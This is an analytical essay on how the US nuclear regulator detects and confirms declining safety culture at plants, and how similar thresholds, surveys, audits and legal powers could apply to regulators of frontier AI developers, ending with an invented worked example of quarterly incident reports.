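In 2015 the NRC raised the threshold and removed the regional office's judgement from the rule. A plant now had a "theme" if six findings in 12 months shared an aspect. It also had one if it reached 20 findings across the area of human performance, or 12 across identifying and resolving problems. The theme became a cross-cutting issue only if it appeared in three consecutive assessments. Staff chose these numbers by looking for outliers in findings from 2009 to 2013.

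The NRC makes these assessments twice a year, each time looking back over 12 months. If a plant's findings rise to just above the threshold in January, the NRC will record a theme that December and again the following June. It will declare an issue in the second December, two years after the problem began.

McKenna reports that the number of green findings then fell by almost 75 per cent from 2015 to 2020, largely because the NRC began putting more weight on risk when deciding which problems to write up. Some staff thought the plants had become safer, but in its own analysis the NRC could not readily attribute the fall to better performance or a better safety culture. Inspectors continued to assign an aspect to about 80 per cent of green findings, so they had hardly changed how they coded them.

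For example, a plant with 20 findings a year would have had about 16 with an aspect, and would have reached the threshold if six of those had the same cause. After a 75 per cent fall, it would have five findings, four of them with an aspect, so it could not reach the threshold even if all four had the same cause.

When the NRC team finished its review in March 2023, no plant had met the new rule for either human performance or problem resolution. Gavrilas (2025) reports in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* that plants had passed the theme thresholds 18 times since 2015, whereas the old threshold of four would have produced 89 themes. Only two cross-cutting issues followed, one about employees' freedom to raise concerns and a recent one in human performance.

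Gavrilas concluded that operators seemed to be correcting problems without the NRC's intervention, because half of the 89 themes would have lasted for only one assessment and only two operators would have had the same theme for more than two assessments in a row. That may be true, but chance clusters also disappear by the next assessment, and so do real ones if inspectors stop writing up minor problems.

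### Whether coded findings predict a decline

The 2023 review also tested whether the codes could predict a plant's move to a worse column. The team counted the findings with an aspect in each area at plants in Column 1, then checked which plants had moved to a worse column the following year. Of the plants with 14 or more human performance findings in a year, 42 per cent moved, compared with 18 per cent of the rest. Of those with six or more problem resolution findings, 43 per cent moved, compared with 17 per cent of the rest.

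These cut-offs marked roughly the worst tenth of plants. Of 100 plants in Column 1, about 10 would get a warning based on human performance findings, and about 4 of those would get worse within a year. Of the other 90, about 16 would get worse. Most warnings would be false alarms, and the regulator would miss about four declines in five. Even so, a plant with a warning would be more than twice as likely to decline as one without.

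This result does not contradict the 2014 review, which looked at formally declared issues instead of counts of findings. But it supports coding causes less than it first appears to. About 80 per cent of findings carry an aspect, so plants with many aspects are mostly those with many findings, and the codes themselves may add little information. A better test would be whether plants with equal numbers of findings do worse when more of the findings share a cause. Pooling 15 years of data may also exaggerate the effect. Most counts of 14 or more findings at a plant probably date from before the change in screening, and if plants also left Column 1 more often in those years, the period explains part of the difference.

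Gavrilas cites the 2023 review as showing that plants that reached the theme thresholds were at least twice as likely to decline. But the published comparison used 14 and 6 findings for the two areas, where the thresholds were 20 and 12. If the NRC relies on this evidence, it has a reason to lower the thresholds.

### Warnings that did not lead to action

Two plants that McKenna leaves unnamed had substantive cross-cutting issues in 2008 and entered Column 3. Inspectors read and accepted the operators' own analyses of the causes, and decided against an independent evaluation of safety culture. Both plants were in Column 3 again in 2010. By 2011 one was in Column 4, and the other was in a special process for plants that are shut down with performance problems. The plant in Column 4 was evidently Browns Ferry in Alabama, judging by a later review's list of plants that reached that level. Browns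 Ferry had cross-cutting issues for a long time. NRC staff used every option the programme gave them, but the review called their efforts "ineffective in creating substantial and sustained improvement".

Two other cases went wrong in different ways:

- **Pilgrim** in Massachusetts had two themes. The regional office recorded its reasons for not declaring an issue, and a later review found that it had followed the rules. The plant ended up in Column 4, where inspectors found several weaknesses in its safety culture that the operator had missed.
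- **Grand Gulf** in Mississippi worried NRC inspectors, who recorded concerns about its safety culture as early as 2016. It passed the threshold for a theme but never had a declared issue. After three white results in four years, it received a yellow one in 2020.

Grand Gulf also fell into a gap between the two programmes. Until 2015, two white results in the same area of performance put a plant in Column 3, where inspectors could evaluate its safety culture independently. The NRC then raised the number to three. The 2023 review team thought an earlier evaluation might have prevented some of the later problems. Some staff and managers disagreed, arguing that the NRC had deliberately raised the threshold for all major oversight, including culture evaluations, and that inspectors at Column 2 plants could already look for causes shared by several white results.

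Hindsight affects these cases, because the NRC examined most of them after the plants had got into trouble. Other plants may have had similar warnings and recovered unnoticed. Still, the NRC knew of weaknesses at Browns Ferry, Pilgrim and Grand Gulf before the plants received their worst ratings, so better coding of causes alone would not have helped.

The team judged the oversight of safety culture highly effective in Column 4, mostly effective in Column 3 and partially effective in Columns 1 and 2. In the first two columns, inspectors identified weaknesses but did not always get operators to act. As a simple remedy, regional managers proposed that NRC managers discuss any concerns about culture with the operator after each quarterly review.

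Complaints from workers have sometimes produced faster results. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, where control-room operators alleged that managers put schedules before safety. The NRC wrote to the owner in March 2016, and the owner replied in April with a list of changes, including to senior management. Lochbaum, who worked for an advocacy group, argues from this and similar cases that owners had more information than the NRC but acted only when the NRC intervened. He chose the cases himself, so they do not show how often such a letter leads to changes.

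### The changes of 2026

*Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records that the commissioners approved a simpler system in January 2026. Inspectors now choose among three broad areas instead of 23 aspects. Gavrilas had argued that choosing an aspect was often subjective and time-consuming, and that plants had passed the area thresholds twice as often as the aspect threshold. The drawback is that an operator learns very little about what to fix from a broad area such as "human performance".

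The new manual drops the threshold of six and keeps the totals of 20 and 12. No number of white results can now add up to put a plant in Column 3. By contrast, NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) adds guidance for inspecting the work environment at a Column 2 plant if a safety culture problem is found.

The number of findings is likely to fall again. In March the NRC's commissioners approved stricter criteria for writing up a problem, and Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) notes that the NRC expects fewer findings of very low significance. The team inspection of how a plant resolves its problems will happen every three years, with two inspectors instead of four. Total routine inspection hours will fall by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

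The NRC justifies the cuts by the improved performance of American plants since 2000. If it is right, few plants will reach 20 findings because few will have enough problems. But few would reach 20 even if safety culture got worse, because inspectors will have fewer hours and the filter for findings will be stricter. The commissioners seem aware of this. In January they told staff to re-evaluate the theme thresholds or find another objective method, and *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records their order to assess the changes' cumulative effects later. The manual issued in May still kept the old totals.

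### Counts and shares

An AI regulator could avoid part of this problem by setting its threshold as a share of incidents. If "warning not passed on" is normally the main cause of 20 per cent of incidents, a rise to 40 per cent would stand out even if the total number of reports had fallen.

However, shares are unreliable when there are few incidents. Each alarm in the table is set so that, if the normal share is 20 per cent, chance alone triggers it in about 2 per cent of years.

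| Incidents in a year | Alarm at | Chance of detecting a rise to 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7 with the same cause | 39% |
| 60 | 19 with the same cause | 93% |

A cause's share of incidents can also mislead when there are plenty of incidents. If every kind of failure doubles, all the shares stay the same. If a company eliminates its mistakes with contractors, the shares of all the other causes rise although nothing else has got worse. The regulator should therefore track both the share and the number of incidents per agent-hour for each cause. It could question the company if either measure rises, and inspect only if both do.

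Some causes need a much lower threshold. Under the NRC manual, a single finding that employees were afraid to raise safety concerns is enough to establish a theme, if the problem affected more than one person. Frightened employees report less, so a regulator that waited for 12 such findings might never receive them. An AI regulator should treat retaliation against staff the same way.

### Keeping the threshold valid when the rules change

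AI reporting rules will change more often than nuclear ones, and a narrower definition of a reportable incident could unintentionally make a threshold for action too high to reach. The regulator can prevent this by applying the old and new definitions to the same year of events and adjusting the threshold in proportion. If 40 events were reportable under the old definition and 16 are under the new one, a threshold of 20 should fall to about 8.

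That adjustment is only approximate, because a new filter will mostly remove minor events, which may have different causes from the rest. Developers should therefore keep a coded list of the events that no longer qualify, and the regulator should sample it for a year or two before settling on a new threshold.

If a regulator left out incidents that an AI developer found itself, it would lose most of the record, since most reports come from the companies. The NRC now leaves out white findings that operators identify themselves. This encourages operators to look for problems, although Gavrilas concedes that it could mask declining performance. Responding more lightly to problems that a company finds and fixes promptly would give the same encouragement while keeping them in the count.

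### Graded responses and a named respondent

How many false alarms a regulator can accept depends on how it responds to an alarm. Six false alarms in ten would be intolerable if each alarm led to a fine, but acceptable if each led to one letter, because the ten letters would reach four companies that are about to get worse. The NRC's rule after 2015 combined a high threshold with a mild first response, which gave up early warning and saved little work.

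The NRC's response also escalates slowly. When the NRC declares a cross-cutting issue, its staff must follow up, but they do not have to ask the operator for a written explanation. They may request one if the same issue appears in a second consecutive letter, which in the earlier example is about two and a half years after the findings began to accumulate. If the issue persists, a senior official may meet the company's board.

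An AI regulator with quarterly reports could move faster:

| Step | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the rate or share of one cause passes its limit | a written question to a named executive, who must reply within 30 days |
| 2 | both measures pass their limits, or the reply is inadequate | an inspection of the incident files and the promised fixes |
| 3 | the pattern continues for two more quarters | an independent assessment of safety culture; a meeting with the board |
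| 4 | the assessment finds a danger that the company has not corrected | binding limits on the activity concerned |

A severe incident should go straight to an inspection, since nobody needs a pattern before investigating a major breach.

The executive in step 1 should be the one who signs the periodic report. If the regulator writes to the company instead, the letter can circulate between the legal and safety departments until somebody drafts a harmless answer. The named executive has to state what caused the pattern, what will change, by what date, and which figure should improve as a result. The regulator needs that figure because operators can accept every criticism and still not improve, as at Browns Ferry. If the figure has not improved by the stated date, the regulator can go to step 2 without debating whether the company meant well.

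Pilgrim shows that the regulator's own decisions also need a check. An official who decides not to act on a pattern should record the reasons and set a date to review the pattern. If it is still there on that date, someone else should decide whether to act.

Companies may object that even a polite letter becomes evidence in a lawsuit, and that a low threshold penalises those that report most. Step 1 should therefore carry no penalty, and the regulator should not publish the letters. Before sending one, the regulator should also check how completely the company reports incidents, in case the rise only reflects more candour.

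### Powers in California, New York and the European Union

The NRC can demand answers because every nuclear plant needs a licence from it. Frontier AI developers need no equivalent licence, and the laws that require incident reports mostly let authorities punish individual violations.

| Law | Who enforces it | Power to demand an explanation of a pattern | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Attorney General | none stated in the law | $1 million per violation |
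| RAISE Act (New York) | Attorney General, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | possibly, through the office's regulations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, through its AI Office | yes, if it needs the information to assess compliance | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, but SB 53 does not authorise it to inspect a developer or order a change. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for failing to report an incident or to follow its own published safety framework. The state's power to act on a pattern therefore depends on what the developer chose to put in that framework. For example, if the developer committed to sending every serious warning to a safety committee and five never reached it, the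 state could treat these as five violations. Without that commitment, the same five failures may be legal.

New York's law sets a higher penalty for repeated violations, but not for repeated causes. Its oversight office is more promising, since it will assess large developers and publish annual reports, and can issue regulations. The law is not yet in force, so it is untested whether these powers could oblige a developer to explain a recurring cause.

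The European Commission has the widest powers. It can request documents and information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, make a developer's commitments binding, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. But these powers are better suited to dealing with a dangerous model than with a careless organisation. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models. Five minor incidents in which nobody passed on a warning would probably not meet that test. Signatories to the Code of Practice commit to promoting a healthy risk culture, so the AI Office could instead ask them how a recurring cause fits with that commitment.

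None of the three laws expressly requires a developer to respond when a regulator points out a recurring cause. Legislators could require a reply within 30 days and treat silence as a violation, without creating a licensing system. The Attorneys General in California and New York could enforce this duty with their existing penalties, and a failure to reply is much easier to prove in court than a weak safety culture.

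## Confirming a suspected decline in safety culture

Suppose a developer's reports cite "warning not passed on" often enough to exceed the regulator's action threshold. Managers may have begun to discount warnings, a reorganisation may have separated two teams that used to talk every day, or one overworked on-call group may account for every incident. The reports would look much the same whichever explanation was true. They record what went wrong and what somebody judged to be the cause, but safety culture also affects what people do when nothing goes wrong.

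The NRC's manual, as McKenna quotes it, says that the agency bases its conclusions about a plant's safety culture on assessments by qualified staff, not on counts of coded findings. A recurring cause is a reason to investigate what the company's staff believe, how its managers behave, and what it wrote down before the investigation began.

### Survey scores and plant performance

A staff survey is probably the cheapest way to look inside an organisation. Morrow and colleagues tested how well the answers match a plant's record. They used a survey from the summer of 2010, run with the industry's safety institute, in which 6,333 randomly chosen workers at American nuclear plants were asked to rate statements about their site on a seven-point scale. Nearly half responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers. These came from 63 sites, 97 per cent of the country's total, with an average of 46 per site.

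The researchers averaged each site's answers to 60 questions and compared the result with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011. One measure was the number of allegations, which are complaints to the NRC that something improper has happened at a plant. A negative correlation means sites with better scores had fewer problems. Squaring a correlation gives the shared variance, the proportion of the differences between sites that the two measures have in common.

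| Measure | Correlation, 2010 | Shared variance | Correlation, 2011 | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns | −0.37 | 14% | −0.27 | 7% |
| Allegations | −0.21* | 4% | −0.36 | 13% |
| Findings with a cross-cutting aspect | −0.39 | 15% | −0.20* | 4% |
| Column in the Action Matrix | −0.23* | 5% | −0.30 | 9% |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | 7% | −0.45 | 20% |
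| Workplace accidents | 0.01* | 0% | −0.25* | 6% |

An asterisk marks a correlation that is not statistically significant.

Taken together, these links are unlikely to be due to chance. The overall score correlated significantly in 13 of the 22 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about one. But the links are too weak to be used to judge a single plant. Knowing a site's survey score would reduce the typical error in predicting its unplanned shutdowns that year by only about 7 per cent.

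The differences between the two years are not reliable either. The link with allegations seems to strengthen, but with only 63 sites the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap widely (−0.44 to 0.04 for 2010 and −0.56 to −0.12 for 2011).

For a regulator interested in decline, the bigger problem is that the study measured each site's culture only once, so it could compare plants but not show whether any of them was getting worse. A site with a low score in 2010 may have had an equally low one in 1995. Poor performance could also have lowered the scores, since workers who had been through several emergency shutdowns in the spring may have rated their managers lower in the summer. The 2011 figures don't rule this out, because the researchers did not adjust them for performance in 2010, and a plant with problems one year often has them the next. Morrow and colleagues say that only repeated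 surveys could show whether the relationship is stable, and they set no score that separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one.

A regulator therefore needs a baseline survey, taken before it suspects a decline, and enough respondents to detect a change. Individual scores in the study had a standard deviation of 0.79 points. With 46 respondents a year, a site's average would have to fall by about 0.3 points for the fall to be distinguishable from chance. With 400 respondents, a fall of about 0.1 points would be enough.

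When workers rated their own responsibility for safety, the average was 6.54 out of 7, and the answers had little relation to performance. Answers about whether colleagues promptly identify and report problems were far more useful, correlating at −0.41 and −0.48 with allegations in the two years. A survey of AI developers should ask people what happens around them instead of how conscientious they are.

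### How the NRC assesses a plant in depth

The NRC does not survey plant workers itself. In 2004 its commissioners told staff to rely on inspectors' observations and other evidence the agency already had. For plants in Column 4 of the Action Matrix, it can send a team to assess safety culture on site. NRC's procedure for these assessments, last revised in April 2025, works roughly as follows:

1. The assessors read the plant's own investigations, its culture assessments from the past five years, a year of senior management minutes, and samples of performance reviews and the rules for managers' pay. They look for signs of how the plant weighs safety against production.
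2. They choose people to interview at random from staff lists. They aim for about 20 per cent of the groups closest to the problem and 10 per cent of other major groups, plus every head of a group and the managers above them.
3. They hold individual interviews and focus groups of 90 to 120 minutes.
4. They watch people work, using short checklists. If observation is the main method for some trait, they plan to watch at least 25 activities in a week. They may note, for instance, how often supervisors mention deadlines and how often they mention safety.
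5. They trace one event or decision in detail through interviews, records and observation.
6. They compare the results. At least two assessors, working independently and using at least two methods, must examine each of ten traits, such as decision-making and willingness to raise concerns.

The last step guards against two errors. The result is less likely to come from the method if interviews and observation agree, and less likely to come from one person's impressions if two assessors agree. Under the procedure, assessors should also disregard low morale unless it contributes significantly to weaknesses in safety culture, since unhappy staff can still be careful.

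At Arkansas Nuclear One, the team's concerns prompted the operator to analyse its separate weaknesses together. The operator concluded that management had not focused explicitly enough on safety culture. Unlike a count of incidents, interviews can lead to that kind of finding.

McKenna reports that five plants went through such an assessment between 2006 and the March 2023 review: Palo Verde, Browns Ferry, Fort Calhoun, Arkansas Nuclear One and Pilgrim. None had returned to Column 3 or 4. According to the review, this suggests that the process helps plants fix the underlying problems.

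That none of the five plants relapsed is encouraging but weak evidence, because with so few plants the true risk of relapse could still be as high as 45 per cent. Fort Calhoun closed in 2016 and Pilgrim in 2019, about two years after its assessment, so neither had long to relapse. All five had been among the worst performers in the country, so some improvement was likely whatever the NRC did. They also received far more inspection than other plants, and nobody can separate the effect of the culture assessment from that of the rest of the inspection.

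The review also describes two plants that entered Column 3 in 2010 and 2012. They did not need a full assessment because inspectors found the operators had identified their own weaknesses. Neither plant went beyond Column 2 in the following ten years. A regulator could reasonably start by checking the company's own diagnosis, and assess the company in depth only if that diagnosis is poor.

Routine assessments could be much smaller. One option in the review was to send four or five people for a week every two or three years, an estimated 60 to 80 inspection hours per visit. The commissioners had rejected routine culture inspections in 2004. For AI developers, a visit of this size would provide a baseline for later assessments.

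### When documents, surveys and staff disagree

After the discovery of the hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy agreed to an independent evaluation as part of its plan to restart the plant. Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003) drew on a survey of 661 of the plant's 830 permanent staff, 88 interviews and more than 50 observations of meetings and other work.

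The survey alone would have been reassuring, since the overall score for attention to safety was high. The plant's record on workplace accidents was also among the best in the American nuclear industry. But managers rated attention to safety significantly higher than other staff did, a gap the evaluators had not typically found at other nuclear plants. In interviews, many people said that management still sent mixed messages about safety and production. The observers noticed that junior staff seldom volunteered information or challenged an assumption when senior managers were in the room, and that people exchanged more information when those managers were absent.

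That last pattern would have been hard to detect with a questionnaire, because staff may not notice it themselves. But the evaluators knew about the corroded lid before they began, so they may have found problems more readily than they would have at a plant with a clean record.

An expert panel convened by the FAA found a similar gap at Boeing. Congress had ordered the review after the two 737 MAX crashes. The panel's February 2024 report drew on more than 4,000 pages of company documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews. Boeing's documented safety management system followed international and FAA guidance, but the panel found a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the organisation on safety culture. Many employees did not understand their part in the system, and some doubted that the reporting channels would protect them from retaliation.

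The panel also examined the Boeing employees who do certification work for the FAA. Boeing had reorganised their management to protect them from interference. The panel considered this an improvement but noted that managers could still retaliate through pay and the ranking that decides who is laid off first. An auditor who read only the new organisation chart would probably have missed this.

Like the nuclear survey, the panel's review describes one period. It shows that employees' experience differed from the formal system, but not whether the gap had widened since 2018. The review also came late, years after the crashes and weeks after a door plug blew out of another 737 MAX in flight in January 2024.

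### Weak signals from British inspectors

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) collects evidence about culture before there is a crisis. Sugden (2024), in *Using Cultural “Warning Flags” within the Office for Nuclear Regulation*, explains that inspectors often see things too small to report, such as an untidy work area or a procedure left unused. ONR asks them to note these under nine "warning flags":

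- complacency and overconfidence
- compromised decision-making
- a defensive, adversarial or overly friendly relationship with the regulator
- deviation from standards
- reluctance to share knowledge or compare practice with others
- poorly managed change
- missed learning
- inconsistent leadership
- lack of engagement and personal ownership

In a pilot, about 20 inspectors covering two licensees recorded around 30 observations a month, good and bad. After six months, five of the inspectors printed the notes, sorted them under the flags on wall charts and looked for patterns within each flag. The results helped ONR decide how much attention each site needed and where to intervene. Some flags had no notes, which led inspectors to ask whether their inspections were covering those subjects.

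The method needs few resources and addresses one of the failures at Davis-Besse, where inspectors knew of the signs separately but nobody put them together. Its accuracy is unproven. Sugden, a specialist inspector at ONR, reports that staff and operators found the flags useful but offers no test of whether they predict trouble. People consulted on the draft guidance raised the risk of bias and asked whether inspectors had the right skills. An inspector who already distrusts a company may also notice more flags there.

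AI regulators have no inspectors who routinely work on developers' premises, so they would have far less to record. They could still note what they see in ordinary dealings with developers. An executive signing a periodic report without knowing about an overdue fix would go under inconsistent leadership. Repeated arguments over whether an event was reportable would go under the relationship with the regulator.

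### What could serve for AI developers

No frontier AI developer appears to have published an independent assessment of its safety culture comparable to the one at Davis-Besse. Four sources of evidence could contribute to such an assessment, but they are at very different stages of development.

| Source | Who would have access | In place so far | Promised or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | outside auditors, under contract or by law | limited assessments, mostly of models | audits of whole companies, including safety culture |
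| Embedded evaluators | outside evaluators working inside the company | short visits, such as METR and Redwood's to OpenAI | pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 |
| Confidential staff surveys | the company, unless it must share the results | encouragement in the EU Code of Practice | common questions and a neutral body to run them |
| Whistleblower channels | company directors or public authorities | SB 53's protections and internal channels; an EU reporting channel | wider coverage of staff and contractors |

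*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for audits. Auditors would examine both how a company makes safety decisions and how its models behave, and could read governance records and interview staff. They would periodically assess slow-changing matters, such as safety culture, in depth, with extra reviews after serious incidents or major releases.

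The plan defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. An audit in the next few years could therefore find a weak safety culture but could not prove that a company had hidden nothing.

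Developers also have considerable influence over outside assessments. Most assessments use public information, and when a developer grants more access, it usually does so through a private contract that lets it affect the assessment's timing, scope and publication. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Several contributors to their paper work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain from more auditing, but the safeguards are still sensible.

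Embedded evaluators would see more than visiting auditors because they would be present on ordinary days. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Both commitments are voluntary, and their value for judging safety culture will depend on the terms. The terms that METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI, for example, left out the company's handling of earlier warnings. Evaluators who may only test models will learn little about why staff dismissed a warning, but they could learn a great deal if they can also attend release meetings, read the alert queue and talk to engineers without a manager present.

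An embedded evaluator also risks becoming part of the culture, as may have happened to the NRC's resident inspectors at Davis-Besse. Rotating evaluators every year or two would help, as would letting them report to the regulator without the company's approval.

Staff surveys could start sooner. Under the EU Code of Practice, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. The Code has no standard questionnaire, so each company can choose its own questions and nobody can compare the answers. A neutral body could ask staff at all developers the same questions every year and give the regulator the results. It would need to combine results from small teams, because a manager could guess who gave the only critical answer in a group of six. The NRC's assessors similarly combine small groups when they plan focus groups.

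Whistleblower channels already exist in law, although SB 53 protects only some employees. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential channel in November 2025 for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. But complaint counts are as ambiguous as incident report counts, and one angry group can produce a surge. At the nuclear sites that Morrow and colleagues studied, the number of allegations in 2010 ranged from 1 to 66 per site, averaging 6.

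Allegations are more useful as a reason to visit. McKenna describes a case in which the NRC asked a plant to investigate whether staff in its radiation protection department were afraid to speak up. The plant found that they were and acted quickly, and a follow-up inspection found that the fear had gone before the department's performance could decline. An AI regulator would need the power to require such an investigation and to check the result.

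### Coached answers

A company that expects an assessment can choose who attends interviews, rehearse the answers, repeat its safety slogans the week before or pay managers a bonus for good survey scores. Some preparation is harmless, since staff are entitled to know why an assessor is questioning them. Preparation does harm when it leads people to give the answers they think their employer wants.

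The NRC's procedure makes this harder. Its assessors draw the names themselves and question any substitutions. They ask supervisors who turn up in groups of ordinary staff to leave, offer a private interview to anyone who wants one, and destroy their records of who took part in a focus group. They do not accept one person's account unless another source supports it.

Interviewers can also ask for facts they can check, such as when a team last stopped a training run. It is much harder to invent such an event than to say that safety comes first, because the logs will show whether it happened and messages from that day will show how managers reacted. Records that predate the assessment are especially valuable for these checks, and AI developers probably have many of them, since so much of their work is recorded in writing. Former employees are also useful because the company can no longer brief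 them, though some may hold a grudge and others may have signed agreements that limit what they can say.

The NRC's procedure warns that people being observed may behave differently or avoid sensitive subjects. But keeping this up through 25 meetings is difficult, and at Davis-Besse observers in the room still noticed that people were silent in front of senior managers.

Repeating the assessment makes it even harder for a company to coach its staff. If different assessors return every year with the same core questions and some new ones, the company has to keep its staff's answers consistent with one another and with a growing body of records. A sudden rise in survey scores would need an explanation if complaints to the regulator were also rising.

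Using several methods helps only if they can fail separately. If coaching hides a real problem from each of three methods half the time, and the methods fail independently, all three will miss it one time in eight. But a single staff briefing can distort the survey, the interviews and the focus groups together, so using all three may be little better than using one. At least one method has to use evidence that a briefing could not change, such as old messages, past decisions or the accounts of people who have left.

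## A worked example of two years of quarterly reports

The developer and all the figures in this example are invented. The hours its agents work quadruple over eight quarters. Each quarterly report gives a main cause for every event, and the example tracks one cause, a known problem left unfixed. Three months after each quarter ends, auditors estimate how complete its report is.

| Quarter | Agent-hours (millions) | Reported incidents and near misses | Serious incidents among them | Completeness | Reports of a known problem left unfixed |
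|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 40 | 0 | 80% | 4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 47 | 1 | 80% | 5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 57 | 0 | 75% | 8 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 67 | 0 | 70% | 11 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 79 | 1 | 65% | 16 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 92 | 0 | 60% | 21 |
| 7 | 3.3 | 106 | 1 | 55% | 29 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 120 | 1 | 50% | 36 |

### What four regulators would conclude

Four regulators who use different parts of this table would reach four different conclusions.

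| What the regulator uses | Quarter 1 | Quarter 8 | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 0 | 1 | no clear trend |
| All reports | 40 | 120 | three times as much trouble |
| Reports per million agent-hours | 40 | 30 | a quarter safer |
| Estimated events per million agent-hours, and causes | 50, with 10% from known problems | 60, with 30% from known problems | a fifth more dangerous, with one cause growing |

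**Serious incidents only.** The developer has one serious incident in the first year and three in the second, while its agents' hours rise from 5.5 to 12.2 million. If the risk per hour had not changed, at least three of the four incidents would still fall in the second year 63 per cent of the time. NRC staff considered a similar problem with nuclear inspections. If inspectors can write up only problems that had an actual impact, the agency may be less able to spot repeated failures, particularly when a plant restores equipment promptly without fixing the cause.

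A regulator that counts all reports, treats 40 a quarter as normal and sets a fixed limit of 54 would raise an alarm in quarter 3, sooner than with any other method tried here. But the alarm would be right only by luck, because a company that kept to 40 reports per million hours would have filed 60 that quarter and set it off too.

**Reports per agent-hour.** This rate falls every quarter, so the regulator might well cut back its inspections. But the reported rate is the true rate multiplied by completeness. Over the two years, the estimated true rate rises by 20% while completeness falls to 62.5% of its starting level, which produces an apparent improvement of 25% (1.2 × 0.625 = 0.75).

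Dividing the number of reports in each quarter by completeness (the share of reportable events that were reported) gives an estimate of all reportable events. In quarter 8, for example, 120 reports at a completeness of 0.5 give an estimate of 240 events.

| Quarter | Reports per million hours | Estimated events | Estimated events per million hours | Share from known problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
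| 1 | 40.0 | 50 | 50.0 | 10% |
| 2 | 39.2 | 59 | 49.0 | 11% |
| 3 | 38.0 | 76 | 50.7 | 14% |
| 4 | 37.2 | 96 | 53.2 | 16% |
| 5 | 35.9 | 122 | 55.2 | 20% |
| 6 | 34.1 | 153 | 56.8 | 23% |
| 7 | 32.1 | 193 | 58.4 | 27% |
| 8 | 30.0 | 240 | 60.0 | 30% |

If the missing events have the same mix of causes as the reported ones, events caused by known problems left unfixed rise from 5 to 18 per million hours, while events from all other causes fall from 45 to 42. On that assumption, the developer has become worse at fixing problems it knows about and slightly better at preventing other events.

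The rise in the corrected rate is less certain than it looks in the table. Suppose the auditors find 20 events a quarter, or 80 a year. Between the two years, completeness falls from about 75 to 56 per cent, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.01). But the corrected rate rises only from 51 to 58 per million hours, which could easily be chance with so few audited events (p ≈ 0.4). The change in causes is much stronger evidence than this rise.

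### Testing the change in causes

In the first year, 28 of 211 reports (13.3 per cent) cite a known problem left unfixed. In the second year, 102 of 397 (25.7 per cent) do. The standard test for such a difference, which Emory University's *Hypothesis Tests for Proportions (Two Samples)* introduces with an example about height, divides it by its standard error:

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

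Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of reports, and p is the share for both years combined, 130 of 608, or 21.4 per cent. The difference is 12.4 percentage points and the standard error is 3.5 points, so z is about 3.6. If the true share had not changed, a difference at least this large would occur about 4 times in 10,000. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase is about 6 to 19 points.

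The test assumes that the events are independent and that coders apply the same standard in both years. If the events came in clusters of five with a shared cause, p would rise to about 0.11, and the regulator could no longer rule out chance. If a change of coder made 25 of the second year's 102 codes wrong, the corrected difference would no longer be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. NRC guidance refers inspectors to a published set of examples when they choose a code, which should make shifts in the coding standard less likely.

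### When a rule would first have triggered

A regulator would not want to wait two years for this test. Suppose it knows from earlier years that known problems normally account for 10 per cent of reports, and at a rate of 4 per million agent-hours. It could use the following rule:

- It writes to the developer if the number of reports with this cause is so high that, at the normal share, chance would produce it at most 2 per cent of the time.
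- It inspects if the number also passes a limit set in the same way from the normal rate per agent-hour.

| Quarter | Reports | Expected with this cause | Limit for a letter | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4.0 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 47 | 4.7 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 57 | 5.7 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 67 | 6.7 | 13 | 11 |
| 5 | 79 | 7.9 | 15 | 16 (alarm) |

The rule first triggers in quarter 5, when the developer also just reaches that quarter's inspection limit of 16. With one fewer event, the regulator would still have sent a letter after quarter 5 but would have inspected a quarter later. If the report is due 30 days after the quarter ends, the regulator can send the letter in month 16.

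The result depends heavily on the normal share. If that share had been 15 per cent, the letter would not have gone out until quarter 7. A regulator with only the first two quarters of data could not rule out 15 per cent, because 9 events in 87 reports are compatible with a true share of about 6 to 18 per cent.

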